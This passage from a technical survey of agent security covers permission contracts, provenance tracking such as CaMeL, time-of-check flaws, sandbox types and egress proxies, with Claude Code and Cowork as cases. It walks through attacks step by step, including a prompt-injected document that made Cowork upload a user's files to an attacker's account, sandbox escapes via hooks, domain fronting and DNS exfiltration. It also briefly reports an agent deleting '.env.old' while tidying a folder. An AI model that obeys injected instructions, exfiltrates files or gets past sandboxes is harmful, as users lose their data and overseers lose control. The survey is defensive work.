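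1. The agent starts with access to `sales.xlsx` and the folder for the chart. It has no email tool.
2. Once the chart exists, the agent asks for permission to email Sam. The contract lists this request, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle, which the agent must use in the call.
3. The agent sends the chart.
4. The mail server confirms delivery, and PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the tools the model can see.
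5. If a later instruction, injected or not, leads the agent to reuse the handle, PORTICO refuses.

The event that ends a permission must come from a trusted source, such as the mail server here or a test that PORTICO itself launched. The model cannot end or extend a permission by stating that it has finished or needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions. Both completed all ten runs of a test in which the agent later tried to reuse an old permission. PORTICO refused the reuse every time, and the other system allowed it every time. The result confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't show how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work.

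Models completed fewer runs with PORTICO. On coding tasks that required extra permissions partway through, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO and 180 (97%) with a fixed allowlist. In a smaller test on real software projects, it and other models completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions never expired. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and sometimes the agent failed to ask for a new one.

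PORTICO also assumes that every tool call passes through it, that it can tell which files and services a call will affect, and that somebody has written a sound contract. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write. Few users would bother to write one for a one-off chart, so the design probably suits repeated jobs better.

### Fixed rules on every call

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport as a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. A checker consults it before each call and applies rules to the call's arguments as well as its name. For `send_email`, the checker would confirm in turn that the passport is active, that it includes sending mail, that a mail policy exists, and that the call breaks none of the policy's rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. If any of these checks fails, or the checking service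 is down, the call doesn't run. No model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. The median delay was 53 milliseconds.

Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which develops the system, and tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize for tricking an agent into making an unauthorised payment. Attackers successfully manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate under the restrictive policy is probably no higher than about 0.3%.

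The two percentages do not describe the same attacks under two policies. According to a follow-up paper, *APort Vault* (2026), all 879 attempts belonged to a single level of the contest. The headline results also count only attacks. A policy that refused every payment would score 0% too, so a fair assessment would need the share of legitimate payments that went through.

Uchibeke states that the system works only if the agent's harness calls the checker every time and nobody has stolen the signing key. The system also can't prevent harm from an action that the policy permits. For example, if the passport lets the agent email Sam, the system won't stop it from sending him the wrong file.

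### Tracking where data came from

A rule on recipients works only if somebody can list the recipients in advance. A more general approach is to check where each part of a call came from. An address that the user typed deserves more trust than one the agent found in a spreadsheet, even if the two look alike. Auto mode can't make this distinction reliably because its classifier never sees tool results. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier therefore can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it.

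CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of this kind. Its planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program. A separate reading model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted files. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every value with its sources, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

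For the spreadsheet job, the planning model might write:

```python
table = read_sheet("sales.xlsx")
cols  = extract(table, "names of the month and revenue columns")
chart = draw_chart(table, cols)
send_email(to="sam@example.com", attachment=chart)
```

The software labels `table` as coming from `sales.xlsx`. It gives `cols` and `chart` the same label because it computed both from `table`. Sam's address has a different label because it came from the user's request. A sensible policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient come from the user and have the right to see everything that went into the attachment. Sam's address meets the first condition. The user could settle the second by marking the revenue figures as suitable for Sam, or by confirming when the harness prompts them.

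If a cell contains an instruction to email every customer a false invoice, the reading model may try to comply, but it can only return a value for `cols`. The program has no step that emails customers, and the planning model fixed the program's steps before anything opened the file. CaMeL protects the choice of action but doesn't ensure that the data is correct, so a cleverly worded cell might still make the reading model return the wrong column and give Sam a misleading chart.

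This protection makes the agent less flexible. If the user had asked it to send the chart to "the account manager named in the sheet", the address would come from the file, and the policy would stop the email or ask for confirmation. The planning model also can't read the file and change its plan, as the agent did in the original four-call version. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with prompt-injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

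CaMeL depends on suitable policies and a trustworthy user request, so it would not by itself have stopped the phishing exercise at Anthropic, where the employee pasted in the attacker's prompt.

Labels also help only while the system keeps them. If an agent saves a summary of `sales.xlsx` to long-term memory and reads it a month later, the summary may look like the agent's own knowledge. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes carrying the labels into memory, so that anything derived from an untrusted file stays marked as untrusted.

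### Checks that go stale

Even a correct decision to allow a tool call can fail if something changes before the call runs. Suppose the user inspects `chart.png` and approves an email with it attached, but a background script replaces the file with a picture of the payroll before the harness sends the email. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

Agents are prone to time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerabilities because they check and act in separate tool calls, and the model may spend several seconds generating text in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks and tested three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked data had changed, and fusing the check and the action into one tool. With all three together, the share of agent runs containing such a vulnerability fell from 12% to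 8%. These figures count opportunities for an attack, which an attacker would still have to exploit at the right moment.

Browser agents face the same problem over shorter intervals. An agent chooses a button based on its view of a web page, but the page may change before the click arrives, so the click does something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this case, and according to Rashidi's review, the problem affected ten open-source browser agents.

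The usual remedy is to repeat the check just before the action, or to make sure that the action uses exactly what was checked. For an email attachment, the harness could make a private copy of the file, show it to the user and send that copy. Claude Code takes a limited precaution by confirming, when one of its file tools opens an approved file, that the path still leads to the same location. PORTICO also has to recheck a handle just before the action if several calls can run at once.

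A related set of flaws in Claude Code let a command run before the check. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, but it used to read the folder's settings file during startup, before asking. Those settings could define a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. An attacker could therefore publish a software project with a malicious hook, which would run on the computer of anyone who opened the project in Claude Code before they could answer the trust question.

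Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Rashidi describes two of them. One, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, let a project run its own code. The other, scored 7.5, could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the trust prompt before it reads or runs anything from the folder's configuration.

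## Isolating the code that a tool call runs

Once the harness has allowed `python chart.py`, the sandbox limits the damage the script can do. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's software the script can reach. These differences are visible when `chart.py` opens `sales.xlsx`.

Without a sandbox, a Python script can open any file that the user running it can. To open one, Python makes a system call with the file's name. The host's kernel finds the file in its directory tree, checks that the user may read it, and returns a file descriptor, a number the script then uses to refer to the file. When the script reads the file, the kernel supplies the contents from memory if it holds a recent copy. Otherwise, its disk driver fetches them from the hardware.

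### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox keeps this route and adds checks along it. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with its own view of the file tree, assembled from parts of the real one. Many Linux sandboxes also use seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. With both in place, the open works like this:

1. `chart.py` makes the system call to open `sales.xlsx`.
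2. The seccomp filter checks what kind of call it is. It can refuse whole types of call but can't judge a file by its name, because it receives only the memory address where the name is stored.
3. The host's kernel looks up the name in the view that bubblewrap built. If the file isn't there, the open fails.
4. The host's file system and disk driver fetch the data as usual.

With Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, the kernel works out a file's real path and checks it against a written policy, without changing the file tree.

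This difference affects which files the sandbox protects. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package built on both systems, blocks writes to some risky files, including a project's git hooks. These are scripts that git, a version-control program, runs automatically. On a Mac, the kernel checks each write as it happens, so the block also covers projects the agent creates during the session. On Linux, according to Anthropic's documentation, the runtime lists the blocked files only once, at launch. An agent that later downloads a new project could plant a hook in it, and the hook would run outside the sandbox when the user next used git in that project.

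On both systems, the script still calls the host's kernel directly, so the boundary holds only if that kernel has no exploitable flaw in any call the policy permits. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a process sandbox for Linux, explicitly assumes a trustworthy kernel and excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model. Seatbelt may be harder to rank. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a competing Mac sandbox built from microVMs, but still treats the comparison with Seatbelt as an open research question, since Seatbelt shares the host's kernel and also enforces a detailed policy inside it.

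Some developer tools don't work in a process sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic listed `docker`, which manages containers, and `watchman`, which monitors files for changes, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may retry the command outside it, subject to the usual permission checks. If the sandbox can't start at all, for example because bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without a sandbox. Settings can turn off both behaviours. Running without a sandbox after a failed start seems more dangerous than retrying a single command, because a user who misses the warning could work for weeks without the protection they think they have.

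### Containers

Containers use more of the same kernel features. Namespaces restrict what the container can see of the system, and control groups (cgroups) cap its processor time and memory. A container also starts from an image, a packaged file tree with its own programs and libraries. Neither `sales.xlsx` nor the user's private letters are in the container unless somebody attaches them.

A container hardly changes the route of a file-open request. The call passes through a seccomp filter, the host's kernel looks up the name in the container's directory tree, and the host's file system and driver carry out the request. A container therefore hides more of the user's machine than a typical process sandbox does, but it still depends on the host's kernel.

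gVisor's *Security Model* illustrates the danger with Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw. An attacking program opened a particular system file, used several threads to trigger a timing error, and gained control of a page of memory that belonged to the system. Each of these steps used calls that the kernel offers to ordinary programs. gVisor's developers describe code confined only by kernel features as "one system call away from host compromise".

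*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes seccomp, Linux's system-call filter, as the most important security boundary in a container, but notes that a strict filter breaks software. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An operator who knew that the sandbox would only ever run one known script could block most of them. But an agent might install any package halfway through a task, so the filter has to stay loose. That leaves rarely used kernel code exposed, which seems to be where most of the bugs are. Research cited in the paper found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used paths.

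The risk of sharing a kernel depends on who shares it. A company that runs code for thousands of strangers on shared machines can't accept a design in which one kernel flaw exposes every customer. AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand, originally used containers only to separate programs belonging to the same customer, and put different customers in different virtual machines. Containers are sensible for separating one customer's programs from each other, and for running code that the operator's own staff have written and reviewed.

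manveerc (2026), in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, goes further and calls containers insufficient for anything a language model generates, presenting this as a consensus. Practice is more mixed. The same guide reports that Daytona, a sandbox provider, used Docker containers by default, and Anthropic supports unattended runs of Claude Code in an ordinary container with a firewall. On a Mac, the container usually has a virtual machine underneath it anyway, because Linux containers need a Linux kernel. An attacker who escaped the container would land in that virtual machine.

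Many agent failures also don't involve the kernel. The agent that deleted `.env.old` while tidying a folder had permission to change that folder, and a virtual machine with the same folder attached would have allowed the same deletion. A container that holds only the necessary files protects against such mistakes about as well as stronger isolation does, but it's a poor choice for running a script that might contain a kernel exploit on a laptop full of its owner's files.

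### gVisor: a second kernel in an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts another kernel between the script and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. It handles the file-open request as follows:

1. `chart.py` makes the usual system call, and gVisor intercepts it before the host's kernel can act on it.
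2. The Sentry looks up `sales.xlsx` in its own file tree.
3. A separate process called the Gofer controls the sandbox's files. By default it has already given the Sentry handles to the attached folders, and the Sentry makes its own call to the host's kernel to open the file through one of them.
4. The host's file system and disk driver fetch the data.
5. The Sentry returns a file descriptor of its own to the script.

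Calls from `chart.py` never reach the host's kernel directly. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel using only the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The two share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to work against both.

By default, gVisor gives up a little of this protection for speed. According to its security documentation, the Sentry may not open files unless a feature named directfs is on, and according to gVisor's *Filesystem*, directfs is on by default. With directfs off, the Sentry must send each file operation to the Gofer. This is slower, but it leaves an attacker who has taken over the Sentry with fewer host calls to exploit. Either way, the attacker could reach only the folders that the Gofer exposes.

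Software can fail in gVisor if it needs a part of Linux that gVisor hasn't reimplemented. In March 2026, gVisor supported 274 of 350 system calls fully or partly. Most programming languages and libraries fall back on another call when one is missing, which reduces the problems caused by the other 76. By August, gVisor's compatibility list showed Claude Code as compatible and Docker inside the sandbox as partly supported.

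gVisor doesn't slow down pure calculation, since the script's instructions run directly on the processor. System calls take longer. gVisor (2021), in a post on its use at the Chinese payments company Ant, put the cost of intercepting a call at about 800 nanoseconds, against about 70 for a native call. At that rate, a script that made 100,000 calls would lose only about 0.07 seconds. File access can cost more. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents deployed in healthcare, reports sequential reads 20 to 40% slower and an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. Neither mattered much there, because each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. An agent that compiles a large project from thousands of small files would probably notice the difference.

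### MicroVMs

A microVM gives the script a complete Linux kernel of its own and uses the processor's virtualisation features to confine that kernel. Firecracker, which AWS built for Lambda, is the best-known example. Here the request changes form along the way:

1. `chart.py` makes a system call to the guest kernel, the one inside the microVM.
2. The guest kernel looks up `sales.xlsx` in its own file system. If the directory information and contents are already in the microVM's memory, the request ends here.
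3. Otherwise, the guest kernel sends a read request to a virtual disk.
4. The processor switches out of the microVM, and Firecracker, a process on the host, picks up the request.
5. Firecracker reads the matching part of a disk image through the host's kernel, which fetches it from the real disk.

By the time the request reaches the host, it refers to numbered disk blocks and no longer includes the file's name. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security. File systems are large and complicated, and a guest that can only request blocks can't attack the host's file system. With this design, however, Firecracker can't attach a folder from the host, so somebody has to copy `sales.xlsx` into the disk image or send it over a network connection.

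Vulnerabilities in the guest kernel don't by themselves endanger the host, because the boundary depends on the processor, on KVM (the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines) and on Firecracker. KVM has about 120,000 lines of code, and Firecracker had about 50,000 in 2020. An attacker who took over the Firecracker process would still be inside another sandbox, the jailer, which permits 24 system calls plus 30 specific device-control requests. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives a fairly typical reason for choosing this design, describing Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

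Firecracker emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, but leaves out USB, graphics and sound devices. It can't start Windows without major changes. It also needs hardware virtualisation, which not every rented cloud server provides.

A separate kernel doesn't prevent every attack between customers on one machine. In side-channel attacks such as Spectre, an attacker infers secrets from how a shared processor behaves, for example from small timing differences. Agache and colleagues had to take extra measures against these attacks, including turning off the feature that lets two programs share a processor core at the same time. gVisor likewise relies on the host to defend against them.

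### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine can run nearly any operating system, including Windows or a complete Linux desktop. The request to open `sales.xlsx` takes the same route as in a microVM, through the guest kernel, the virtual disk, a monitoring program on the host, the host's kernel and the real disk, but the monitoring program is different. QEMU, which is commonly used on Linux, emulates more than 40 devices and can use up to 270 different system calls on the host. It had over 1.4 million lines of code in 2020.

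A full virtual machine is not a stronger boundary than a microVM. Both rely on the processor to separate two kernels, but QEMU gives an attacker more code to search for flaws, and some of its flaws have led to escapes. People use full virtual machines because of what they can run. gVisor's developers argue that virtualisation hardware doesn't make a system safer by itself, since the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. They have an interest in saying so because gVisor competes with virtual machines, but QEMU's size supports their argument.

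### Start-up time and memory

The available figures come from different machines and years, so they allow only rough comparison. The figure for QEMU's memory comes from *Firecracker* (acolyer, 2020), a blog summary of the paper by Agache and colleagues.

| Technique | Start-up | Added memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | About 30 ms | No second kernel | Wang and Zheng, 2026 |
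| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | About 300 ms | No second kernel | Wang and Zheng, 2026 |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Small, mostly fixed | Wang and Zheng, 2026, for start-up; gVisor's *Performance Guide* for memory |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MB | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Full virtual machine | Seconds | About 131 MB with QEMU | Agache and colleagues for start-up; acolyer for memory, both 2020 |

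Docker's own set-up work probably causes much of the delay that makes a container start more slowly than a microVM, even though the microVM has to boot a kernel. gVisor's developers found that Docker accounted for most of the start-up time in their tests, and gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises starts "in milliseconds". Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock at about 6 milliseconds, but Wang works for the company that develops it, and their figures for other products are approximate.

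Start-up time matters most when every command gets a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond start would take 9 seconds of every minute, and a 30-millisecond start would take 0.9 seconds. An agent that keeps one sandbox for a whole session starts it only once, so even a virtual machine that takes several seconds to start may be acceptable.

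The memory figures for virtual machines don't include the memory assigned to the guest. In an example from AWS, each Firecracker microVM gets 128 MiB by default, much more than the 5 MB that Firecracker adds. A guest kernel also tends to cache file data that the host may already hold. gVisor leaves more of this caching to the host, which saves memory but can slow file access.

### Anthropic's three designs

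Anthropic isolates code with gVisor in claude.ai (its chat service), a process sandbox in Claude Code, and a virtual machine in Claude Cowork (a desktop agent for general office work). It says each choice depends on who uses the product and which files the agent needs.

Claude runs code in claude.ai on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. A bad script can't touch the user's computer, but it could put Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers' data at risk, as at any company that runs strangers' code. gVisor already had a long record against skilled attackers, so Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the newer parts it had built around gVisor. The design also limits what Claude can do, because Claude has no lasting workspace and can work only on files that the user uploads.

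Claude Code would be far less useful under those limits. A developer wants it to work on the project on their machine, with the compilers and test tools already installed there. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts, reasoning that developers can read and understand shell commands. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and the company added the process sandbox, which it says avoids the work of starting and managing a container.

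Most Cowork users aren't programmers. Few office workers could say whether it was safe to run Anthropic's example, `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` from a folder and all the folders inside it. Asking them to approve commands would therefore give almost no protection. Cowork instead runs code in a virtual machine, using the virtualisation software that Apple and Microsoft supply with their systems. The virtual machine contains nothing from the host except the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own configuration folder. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control of that kernel.

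As a result, office workers have a stronger boundary than developers, whose computers often hold more dangerous things, such as keys to a company's live systems. In May 2026, commands in Claude Code's sandbox could by default read almost the whole computer but write only to the working folder. Anthropic's reasoning holds if developers judge prompts well, but its later experiment with paid testers gives some reason to doubt that they do.

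Claude Code's sandbox also protects only people who turn it on. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. The survey included only 68 such users, whom Prasakis recruited through personal contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course. Some may have had a sandbox without knowing it, since Codex turns its own on by default. Inconvenience is part of the problem, as respondents complained about sharing files with the sandbox and setting up their tools again inside it. *ClawLess* (2026) similarly objects that the hardware boundary of virtual machines hinders the agent when its task involves the host itself.

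### What the boundary covers

A sandbox protects against only the code that runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover hooks, file tools or local MCP servers, and when Claude operates the screen, it uses the real desktop. For example, the sandbox might stop a shell command from changing `~/.bashrc`, whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal, but the file-editing tool could still make the change if the permission rules allowed it. For this reason, Anthropic advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone for fully unattended work.

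The alternative is to put the whole agent inside the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can do this without a container or virtual machine by applying the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to all of Claude Code.

Wrapping the whole agent creates a new problem because the agent needs to write to its own settings folder. A manipulated agent could use that access to add a hook or an MCP server, which would run unsandboxed if the user later started Claude Code without the wrapper. The runtime blocks some of these writes automatically, and Anthropic tells users to block the remaining configuration paths.

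Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in the four open-source agents they examined. In each, the code that decides which files the agent may open runs with the same privileges as the code that handles untrusted input. An attacker who takes over the input-handling code could therefore get past the file check as well. An operating system avoids this by putting such checks in the kernel, out of reach of ordinary programs. Some projects, including Docker Sandboxes and Nvidia's NemoClaw, instead run the whole unmodified agent inside a separate secure environment because, according to Pirch and colleagues, adding security to an existing agent is difficult.

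### Running the agent loop inside or outside

Cowork originally ran everything in its virtual machine, including the harness and its agent loop. This had a security advantage over Claude Code because no process outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from isolation. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines which commands to confine, and a successful prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command without the sandbox.

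Running the loop inside the virtual machine also meant that if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond even when the virtual machine has crashed.

Anthropic says moving the harness to the host had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. That is true for `chart.py`, but an attacker who exploited a bug in the harness would no longer be confined to the virtual machine, so the harness now has to be free of flaws too.

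Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some could not work there at all because they needed a database or another program on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators can decide which to allow. A malicious local server would therefore have access to the host, and the virtual machine would not contain it.

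### Isolation from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers, where it watches running programs for signs of an attack and can raise an alarm or stop them. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor Claude's activity. The software runs on the host, where Cowork's virtual machine appears as one opaque process. If `chart.py` started searching the workspace for passwords, the EDR software would have no separate program to examine.

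So far, Anthropic has responded by letting administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards. The logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't replace live monitoring. Anthropic tells other developers to expect the same complaint.

gVisor also hides individual programs from the host, whose process list doesn't include anything running in the sandbox. Since the Sentry handles every system call, however, gVisor can report those calls as they happen to an outside detection system. A virtual machine could offer something similar if its operator installed monitoring software inside it, but an agent that gained full control of the guest might be able to switch that software off.

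## Limiting files, network access and credentials

A script can ruin the folder attached to its microVM even if the microVM has no flaws. If the script has open network access, it can send that folder to a stranger, and if it has the user's password, it can act as the user. For many everyday tasks, these permissions probably matter more than the choice between gVisor and Firecracker.

### Files

A mount attaches a folder from the host to a sandbox. Anthropic offers three kinds in Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. For the sales chart, `sales.xlsx` could be in a read-only folder, with a separate writable folder for the script and the picture. The no-delete mode suits a folder that the agent has to edit and nobody has backed up. It would have kept Claude Code from deleting `.env.old` while tidying a folder. It presumably doesn't stop an agent from erasing a file's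 contents, so users still need backups.

Claude Code's shell sandbox uses lists of paths. Because the default leaves almost the whole computer readable, users have to exclude their private files themselves. Anthropic gives this example for a project's settings file:

```json
"denyRead":  ["~/"],
"allowRead": ["."]
```

The first line blocks the user's home folder, and the second reopens the project inside it. Claude Code merges these lists from company, user and project settings, and an `allowRead` entry overrides a `denyRead` entry. A project's settings can therefore reopen part of a home folder that the company has blocked. To prevent this, the company has to turn on another setting that makes Claude Code ignore every `allowRead` entry except the company's own.

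Any check on a file's path must account for symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point somewhere else. Suppose the harness lets an agent open anything under `/work`, and `/work/notes` is a link to the user's private letters. If the harness checks the path as written, `/work/notes` passes, and the kernel then follows the link to the letters. The harness should follow the link first and check the real location. It must then open the location it checked, because someone could change the link between the check and the opening of the file.

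A Unix socket appears in the file tree like a file, but programs on the same machine use it to exchange messages. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to Docker's socket effectively has access to the host, because the Docker service runs outside the sandbox with extensive powers. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek restricts both files and sockets with AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what particular programs may open. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limits apply even to processes with full administrator rights inside the sandbox.

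A file that an agent writes inside its sandbox can also cause harm later, outside it. If a malicious spreadsheet cell leads the agent to add a few lines to `chart.py`, those lines can do little while the script stays in the sandbox. But if the user later runs the script from an ordinary terminal, the added lines run with all the user's rights. Programs may also run an agent's files automatically, as git does with the hooks in a project. In July 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding agents and listed five as fixed. Most of the seven relied on trusted software outside the sandbox acting on files the agent could write.

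Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent changes a file that the host might run automatically. They also suggest recording which files the agent wrote and which the user wrote. This record would help with `chart.py`, which no list of dangerous filenames would include.

### A network request, step by step

An egress proxy is a program that outgoing connections must pass through and that blocks those that break the rules. It should run outside the sandbox, where the code it restricts can't switch it off. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes the design used by Vercel, a cloud company that sells microVM sandboxes. Suppose `chart.py` needs a plotting library, and the agent uses the installer `pip` to download it from `pypi.org`, the public index of Python packages.

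1. `pip` looks up the numerical address of `pypi.org`. The host redirects the query to Vercel's firewall, which filters lookups by the sandbox's list of permitted domains.
2. `pip` tries to connect to that address. The host redirects this connection to the firewall as well, and the firewall keeps a note of where it was going.
3. `pip` begins to set up encryption with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Its opening message includes the hostname in readable form, and the firewall checks this name against the allowlist.
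4. The firewall checks the address against the permitted and forbidden address ranges.
5. If both checks pass, the firewall connects to the site and relays the encrypted traffic without reading it.

The firewall has to filter DNS lookups because a lookup can carry data out of the sandbox even when every connection is blocked. A program can put a few characters of a stolen file into a made-up hostname, and the query will reach whoever runs the name server for that domain.

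The address needs its own check because a domain's owner can point the domain at any address, including one on a company's private network. JuliaLang's *Deno*, a security advisory, describes such a flaw in Deno, a program that runs JavaScript. Deno compared the hostname with its list of blocked destinations but didn't check the address the name led to, so a script could reach a blocked machine under another name. Deno's developers have fixed the flaw.

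Permissions can also change during a task. Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package index while trusted set-up code installs what the job needs, then removing it before any generated code runs. This works well when someone knows the requirements in advance, but an agent that finds it needs another library partway through would have to request access again.

### What the proxy can't see

Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by hostname, without decrypting the traffic. It can detect that a command is contacting `github.com`, but not whether the command is downloading a library or uploading `sales.xlsx` to an attacker's project there. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can give attackers a way to steal data.

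The hostname may also be false, because the code inside the sandbox supplies it. In domain fronting, a program puts a permitted hostname in the part of the connection that the proxy can read and a different one inside the encrypted request. If one hosting company serves both sites, it may deliver the request to the second site.

A proxy can close these gaps by decrypting the traffic. The operator configures the sandbox to trust a certificate authority the operator controls, so the proxy can present itself as the destination site. The proxy reads the request, applies its rules, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Anthropic suggests a custom proxy of this kind for users who need stronger protection. Such a proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. Vercel's firewall decrypts only traffic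 to domains whose rules require it.

DeepSeek filters network traffic at a lower level. The framework that trains its models specifies which services each sandbox may use, for example allowing Python's package index but not NPM, the JavaScript one. The platform enforces this with eBPF programs, which are small pieces of code that run in the host's kernel. They filter traffic by address, port and protocol and reject anything outside the allowlist. Each sandbox has its own rules, and the platform can replace them when a task enters a new stage. These filters aren't limited to web traffic, but they can't distinguish between two websites at the same address.

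| What the filter examines | Example | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Address, port and protocol | DeepSeek's per-sandbox rules | Two sites that share an address |
| Hostname | Claude Code's built-in proxy | An upload and a download, or a true hostname and a false one |
| Hostname and address | Vercel's firewall by default | An upload and a download |
| Decrypted request | Vercel's firewall, for selected domains | Proper and improper uses of a function it permits |

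Proxies can also have flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers two ways around Claude Code's proxy that the researcher Aonan Guan reported and Anthropic has since closed. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (October 2026) reported that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let code send data past the allowlist, and that Vercel had no patch at the time.

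### How files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own API

When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, its virtual machine could contact only the domains on an allowlist. One was `api.anthropic.com`, the company's own API, without which Cowork couldn't work. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated how an attacker could use this entry to steal a user's files:

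1. The user puts a document from the attacker in the folder that Cowork can open. The document contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the document and follows the instructions.
3. It uploads other files from the folder to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for customers, using the attacker's key.
4. The egress proxy finds `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist and lets the request through.
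5. Anthropic's server accepts the key and stores the files in the attacker's account, where the attacker can collect them.

PromptArmor wrote that the weakness in Claude's code execution environment was already known when Cowork launched. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

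Anthropic's fix gives the virtual machine a token for its own session and adds a proxy inside the machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects an upload made with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and the attacker's key was valid. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default. There, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.

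Anthropic concludes that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain permits everything anyone can do through it, which in this case included uploading files to an attacker's account. Narrower rules on the type of request wouldn't necessarily have helped. If Cowork also had to upload files for legitimate tasks, the attacker's upload would have differed only in the account that received it.

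Two of Anthropic's other conclusions are less convincing. It says its custom proxy was the piece that failed, but the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. It also says its model-level defences had nothing unusual to catch. That is reasonable for its phishing exercise, in which the user pasted in the malicious prompt. But in the Cowork attack, a document contained instructions for the agent to upload the user's other files with an unfamiliar key, which is the sort of prompt injection those defences are meant to stop.

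Agents that DeepSeek was training used package services for the Go programming language to retrieve code hosted on GitHub, looking for existing solutions to their tasks. A package service that seems harmless can therefore give agents access to much of the world's published code.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Developers often give a program its password or key in a file or an environment variable, a named value that the program can read when it runs. Any other program in the same sandbox can usually read the password or key too. Malicious code can copy it to another machine, and an attacker can keep using it after the sandbox is gone.

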